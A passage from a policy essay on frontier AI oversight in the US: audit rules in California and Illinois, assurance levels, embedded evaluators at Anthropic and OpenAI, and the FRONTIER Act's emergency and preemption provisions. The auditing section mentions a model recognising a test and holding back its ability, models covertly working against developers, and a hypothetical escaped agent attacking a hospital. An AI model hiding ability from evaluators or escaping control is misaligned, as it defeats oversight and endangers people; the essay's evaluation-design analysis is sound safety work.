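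| Who may audit? | Registered auditors from 2029; the state may designate some as verifiers | Anyone with demonstrated competence, if neither side has a financial interest in the other |
| What is the standard? | Recognised standards where they exist; designated verifiers propose their own methods | The Act's rules, including compliance with the developer's own framework |
| Who pays? | The developer; a designated verifier's fee can't depend on the result | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result |
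| Does an audit help in court? | It is relevant but not conclusive | The audit rules give no protection |

### How much an audit can assure

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish between kinds of audit, because an auditor who spent a week with the public model and one who spent six months inside the company can both report that they found no problem. At the first level, roughly the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly comment on a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's word and judges the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels, which no auditor can reach yet, require still less trust, and at the fourth an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the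 first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Auditors get more access at higher levels. This can include access to the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company used its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff.

They define the frontier systems that need an audit as those no more than a year behind the best. Because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, they propose that each report state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as a model's settings, and auditors would periodically recheck slower ones, such as a company's safety culture. This fits the industry better than the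 yearly audit in Illinois. At the pace of Anthropic's revisions in the spring of 2026, one annual audit would have to cover about ten versions of its safety policy.

### Auditing one claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising this work around specific safety claims, which the developer makes and the evaluators try to verify or falsify. Apollo studies whether AI models deceive their developers and designed the method for that danger, but it also suits hacking risks.

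Imagine that a developer claims its model can't break into a well-defended company network without expert help. The auditor first has to make the claim testable. The two sides settle on a network of 50 up-to-date machines with active monitoring, allow $10,000 of computing per attempt, and agree that "can't" means succeeding less than 5 per cent of the time. What the auditor can learn then depends on its access:

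| Access | What the auditor can learn | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The public version of the model | Whether the model agrees to help | Ability hidden behind refusals |
| A version without safeguards, and the developer's best tools | How often the model succeeds | Ability that better tools or more training would bring out |
| The developer's test records and training data | Whether the developer dropped bad results or trained the model on the test | Tests that nobody recorded |
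| Logs of internal use and interviews with staff | Whether the model has already done something similar | Whatever the staff don't know or won't say |

Suppose that the auditor gets all of this, runs 60 attempts without safeguards and sees no success. It can then be 95 per cent confident that the model succeeds in less than 5 per cent of attempts. The claim as agreed has survived, but a criminal doesn't have to stop after one attempt. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

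$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 4 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 56 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that this chance is below 5 per cent, the auditor would need to see about 1,170 attempts fail in a row. That would cost $11.7 million, which a leading developer could easily afford but a small non-profit could not.

Even 1,170 failures would leave some doubt. Every attempt used the same tools, so they may all have failed because the auditor didn't know a trick that real attackers know. The model may also have recognised the test and held back. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason that testing only the finished model isn't enough. The auditor could compare the finished model with copies saved earlier in training, or train it briefly on hacking tasks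 to see whether a hidden ability appears. After all this, the auditor could honestly report that this version, with these tools, never broke into this network, which is useful but much narrower than saying that the model can't. The finding would lapse if the developer retrained the model or improved its tools.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies themselves have promised the deepest access so far. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and both companies then signed the White House accord, which includes a pledge on outside auditors.

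Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) then announced that a team from METR had started work and would publish its risk assessments.

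METR's terms are fairly generous. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six evaluators have desks at Anthropic, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. They can't normally see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove passages in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that METR can only publish, while bank examiners work for a government that can order the bank to change.

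OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will study whether models covertly work against their developers, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will review the company's own tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

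Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot with narrow terms, in which a team of six works at OpenAI for four months. The team may question only employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo is allowed to explain the limits on its work publicly, so that readers can take them into account when judging its results.

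Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded, apparently correctly given the published terms, that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

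It is too early to judge the results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, describes a six-week pilot, so that pilot is unlikely to finish before Christmas.

### Who pays, who competes and who is qualified

Credit rating agencies are the standard warning about auditors paid by the companies they audit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid the agencies to rate those bundles, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could hire another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Many investors also had rules that allowed them to buy securities with a top rating, so they wanted the rating even when they doubted it.

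California had good reason not to let a certificate protect developers in court, because developers would then want the certificate whether or not it was accurate. But without that protection, a developer has little reason to pay for an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest creating demand through government contracts and insurance instead. That seems sounder, because an insurer that relies on a lenient audit stands to lose its own money.

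California's rule for designated verifiers and the Illinois Act both forbid fees that depend on the result, but a company can still decline to rehire an auditor it found too strict. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for lenient auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. For example, all developers could pay into a fund that a public body would use to hire auditors and assign them to companies. The US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which studied the idea and did not adopt it.

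The conflict-of-interest rules also differ in scope. Illinois bars auditors with a "financial interest" in the developer, but a lawyer could argue that a joint business group like Accenture's doesn't count as a financial interest. AB 1405 is broader and covers any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

Competition can also reward verifiers for leniency. Suppose that leniency brings a verifier an extra $10 million a year, but that if caught it would lose a licence worth $60 million in future profits. Leniency is then profitable unless the government has at least a one-in-six chance of catching it each year. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, that could revoke a verifier's accreditation. Several of them work at organisations such as METR and Apollo that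 assess AI companies. They therefore have an interest in the demand for audits, but the proposal would also constrain their employers.

There are also very few qualified people. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect the assessment of both. Accreditation and joint teams from several organisations would help over time, but strict rules on conflicts of interest make the shortage worse, because many of the people who understand these models have recently worked for the companies that make them. AB 1405 enlarges the pool by letting licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence. Accountants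 know a lot about independence, but few could judge the quality of a hacking test.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that AB 1405 was premature because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, according to Citizen Portal. The objection was fair. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those were developed for financial accounts, and nothing comparable exists for the safety of an AI model. SB 813 leaves the task of developing standards to working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

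Officials could test verifiers directly, even though they can't measure the chance of a catastrophe. They could secretly train a model to hide a hacking skill, give it to every verifier and publish which of them found it. The test would cover only the kinds of hidden skill officials knew how to plant, but it would give verifiers something to compete on besides price.

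## The proposed federal statute and the dispute over state laws

A statute is the usual remedy for policy that a president can revoke or keep private. Congress would have to write down the duties and what triggers them, courts could hold officials to the text, and a later president couldn't undo the law alone. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made this case in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, June 2026), calling for a framework "durable enough to survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities".

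Congress has not passed a federal statute on frontier AI risk, largely because any bill must decide what happens to state laws. Technology companies want a federal law to replace the state laws. Safety groups and many state legislators don't want the only binding American rules on frontier models replaced by weaker ones. President Trump resists anything that might slow the industry. A bill that satisfies one of these groups therefore tends to lose the support of another.

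### Attempts to displace state law

Republicans in Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws without offering federal rules in their place. Their 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on those laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that the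 order can't do so by itself, because preemption normally requires a federal statute or an agency rule made under one. The task force can only ask a court to find that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution.

Pressure can still affect state laws before any court rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, while suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending. In February 2026, the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Neither case proves the pressure was decisive, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the industry's request for a veto.

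On 20 March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with a legislative framework, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Latham & Watkins noted that the framework would leave states free to apply their general child-protection laws to AI. Because the framework was only a request, state laws stayed in force while developers waited to see whether Congress would act.

### New York's RAISE Act

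The dispute most directly concerns the laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like California's vetoed SB 1047, that version would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace most of its text with language close to SB 53, California's disclosure law. The amendments, which the legislature finished in early 2026, removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

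New York's amended Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California gives them 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, with which large developers must register. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so federal preemption could end it before the state has enforced it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers of models above the same threshold as SB 53, 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. It then adds duties in tiers, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

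| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

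The bill copies much of this from the state laws but corrects some of their weaknesses. Under SB 53, each company decides how much to promise in its framework. The bill would instead require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. The bill also counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had happened. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day a violation continues.

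Licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model can meet this standard even if it lacks a safeguard that would prevent far more harm than it costs. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion and expected harm of $30 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would cut the harm to $5 billion. The model passes without the safeguard, but a court applying the ordinary test of reasonable care would require it. The bill's test also allows more danger from a model the more useful it is. If the verifier recommends changes, the developer must explain what it will do about them, but the bill itself doesn't require the developer to adopt them.

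The rule for updating thresholds is worse, because the Under Secretary may only raise them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years, taking account of more efficient algorithms, but could not lower them to cover smaller models that more efficient training had made dangerous.

The Under Secretary would also license verifiers, read incident reports and advise on emergencies. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists these tasks and objects that the bill does little to set up an office for them. The July text supports this objection. It creates the position in a definition, lets the Secretary of Commerce choose who fills it, and provides no money beyond fees to cover the cost of registration.

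### The emergency power

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The bill answers the five questions about this power as follows:

| Question | The bill's answer | What it leaves open |
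|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Any developer of a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including modified copies of a restricted model | Nothing about coverage above the threshold, but it leaves out dangerous models below it |
| What triggers action? | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk | How likely the harm must be, and which tests count |
| What duty follows? | Obey the order, which must state the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them | How far the restrictions will go |
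| Who decides? | The Secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary | What methods the Secretary will use |
| How can it change? | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days, and the Secretary must lift them once the risk has passed | How many times the Secretary may renew them |

The bill is least predictable in its trigger, an "imminent" catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster above a set size. Read literally, the bill requires the risk to be imminent, not the harm, so a model with a small but material chance of causing a disaster in five years already presents that risk today. A judge might read "imminent" more narrowly, but a developer can't count on it. Before any final finding, a technical assessment must apply any methods the Secretary has published for judging such risks, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary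 to publish any.

The limits on the power are much more precise. Normally the Secretary must first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but may skip this step if the danger is too close. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. If the order is issued on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. If the developer requests the hearing on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order ends by 15 April unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, backed by written findings. A final order issued that day would last until 14 July, and each renewal needs new findings based on current facts.

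A federal court in Washington could review the final order, but only for legal error or arbitrary decision-making. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections to the power itself. A developer could therefore lose 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence, longer than the nineteen days for which Anthropic withdrew its models in June. The developer would, however, know the Secretary's preliminary reasons and the latest date the order could end. The Secretary would also have to publish final orders, with secrets redacted.

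Section 8 also bars any federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would have made the June export controls on Anthropic unenforceable if officials had justified them by citing such a risk. Officials could still try to rely on ordinary national security grounds, and a court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

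Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days but would get no special power to cancel it. The usual model for an override is the National Emergencies Act, under which Congress can end a presidential emergency by passing a joint resolution. But the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress voted to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. Some reformers want emergencies to end after a fixed period unless Congress approves them. For AI, this would prevent endless renewals, but an order restricting a dangerous model could lapse because Congress was deadlocked. A compromise would let the Secretary renew an order once and require a vote in Congress for any further extension.

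Another way to limit the power is to allow its use only after a specified event. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Everyone can see whether such an incident has happened, so this trigger is more predictable than one based on a forecast of danger, but the government could order a shutdown only after the first disaster.

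### Three versions of preemption

Section 9(b) of the July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" invites a lawsuit, since California's law is already in force. But Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The sponsors changed their approach twice in 2026:

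| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft called the Great American AI Act | Introduced as H.R. 9925 | Trahan's summary of a rewrite, without full text |
| Subject | Frontier models, plus workforce training, AI literacy and cybersecurity | Frontier models | Frontier models, with more incident reporting |
| State laws | Three-year preemption | Preemption in three areas, with no end date | Only less strict laws give way |

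Industry, civil society and labour groups objected to the June draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year preemption. The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed the subjects on which it displaced state law, according to Capitol Releases. But they also removed the preemption's expiry date, so a state that lost its audit law would need Congress to restore it.

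The July clause would still let states regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, so California could probably continue its nuisance suit against OpenAI. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that California should be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and require independent testing throughout development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Section 9(b) clearly covers the testing requirement. It doesn't cover the shutdown power, though a developer could argue in court that the state's power conflicts with the federal one.

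The clause bars states from requiring reports about incidents involving any "AI model", but the federal reporting duty that replaces state law covers only models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If an agent built by Dogwood, the small cybersecurity firm in the earlier example, escaped and attacked a hospital, neither the federal government nor a state could use an AI incident law to make Dogwood report it.

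The bill's start dates would create another gap. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would preempt state laws on these subjects as soon as the bill took effect. The federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would begin a year later. Verifiers would come later still, because very large developers would not need one until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had warned in June that passing preemption before the slower parts of a federal system exist could leave no working law in the meantime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours compulsory audits, praised the July bill but asked Congress to keep state laws until their federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases. Congress could do this by ending each state duty only when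 the matching federal duty begins.

On 19 November Trahan outlined a rewrite based on "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. Politico reported that the rewrite would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

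### One national rule or a federal floor

The sponsors argue for a single rule because the risks cross state lines. Companies add that complying with many different laws is expensive. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel on 1 December that states could define AI products differently and that small firms would bear the heaviest costs. He also described online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

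That conflict is real, but the frontier laws have not produced one as severe. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold and exempt small companies from most of the duties. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours meets both New York's and California's deadlines. Complying with all three laws therefore costs closer to what the strictest one would cost alone than to three times that amount, although companies still have to file separate reports and watch for differences in definitions.

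CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. CCIA represents companies that would gain from preemption, and the estimate depends on its own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI and how much more productive AI would make them. About $561 billion (94 per cent) of the total is extra tax revenue from faster adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, most of which probably have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of the value of displacing three frontier laws that apply mainly to a few large companies.

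Supporters of a floor argue that states can respond sooner when the technology changes. Fiefia, speaking on the same panel, objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He attributed the freeze to the FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft. His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, which has no time limit. Three states have enacted frontier laws and Congress has enacted none, which also supports his position. Although he opposes broad preemption, he accepts that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

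A federal floor makes the law less predictable, because any state could add a duty at any time. It also requires a test of which law is stricter. New York's 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but a state law that required reports of more kinds of incident and allowed 15 days for them would be stricter than the federal law on coverage and weaker on speed. Congress could tell courts to compare each duty separately, so that the state's wider list survived and the federal deadline applied to every incident on both lists. Otherwise, a developer might need a court ruling to learn which parts of the state law still bound it.

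### What the November elections changed

Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, though the poll doesn't show how many were thinking of frontier safety rather than electricity bills. One of the new members is Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

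The election result weakened the case for giving up state laws to win Republican votes in the House. Trahan released her rewrite sixteen days after the election. H.R. 9925 is still in committee and will expire with the current Congress on 3 January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce some version of it. In early December, the podcaster Rob Wiblin reported hearing in Washington that preemption was "basically off the table" for the rest of the session (*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

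Passing a law will still be hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and, if everyone voted, 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Trump might sign a bill that gave companies a single national rule and protected them from improvised orders, but a federal minimum that states can exceed removes much of the first benefit. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026) predicted that passage would be difficult, partly because of the president's hostility to anything that could hinder the industry.

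Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take work from their committees. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence. On 30 November Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use powerful new models to build their successors. Casar replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

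States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, six more than before. California's legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through on Newsom's recommendations. If legislators create a shutdown power before Congress agrees on one, developers there will have to plan for it without knowing whether a later federal law will preempt it.
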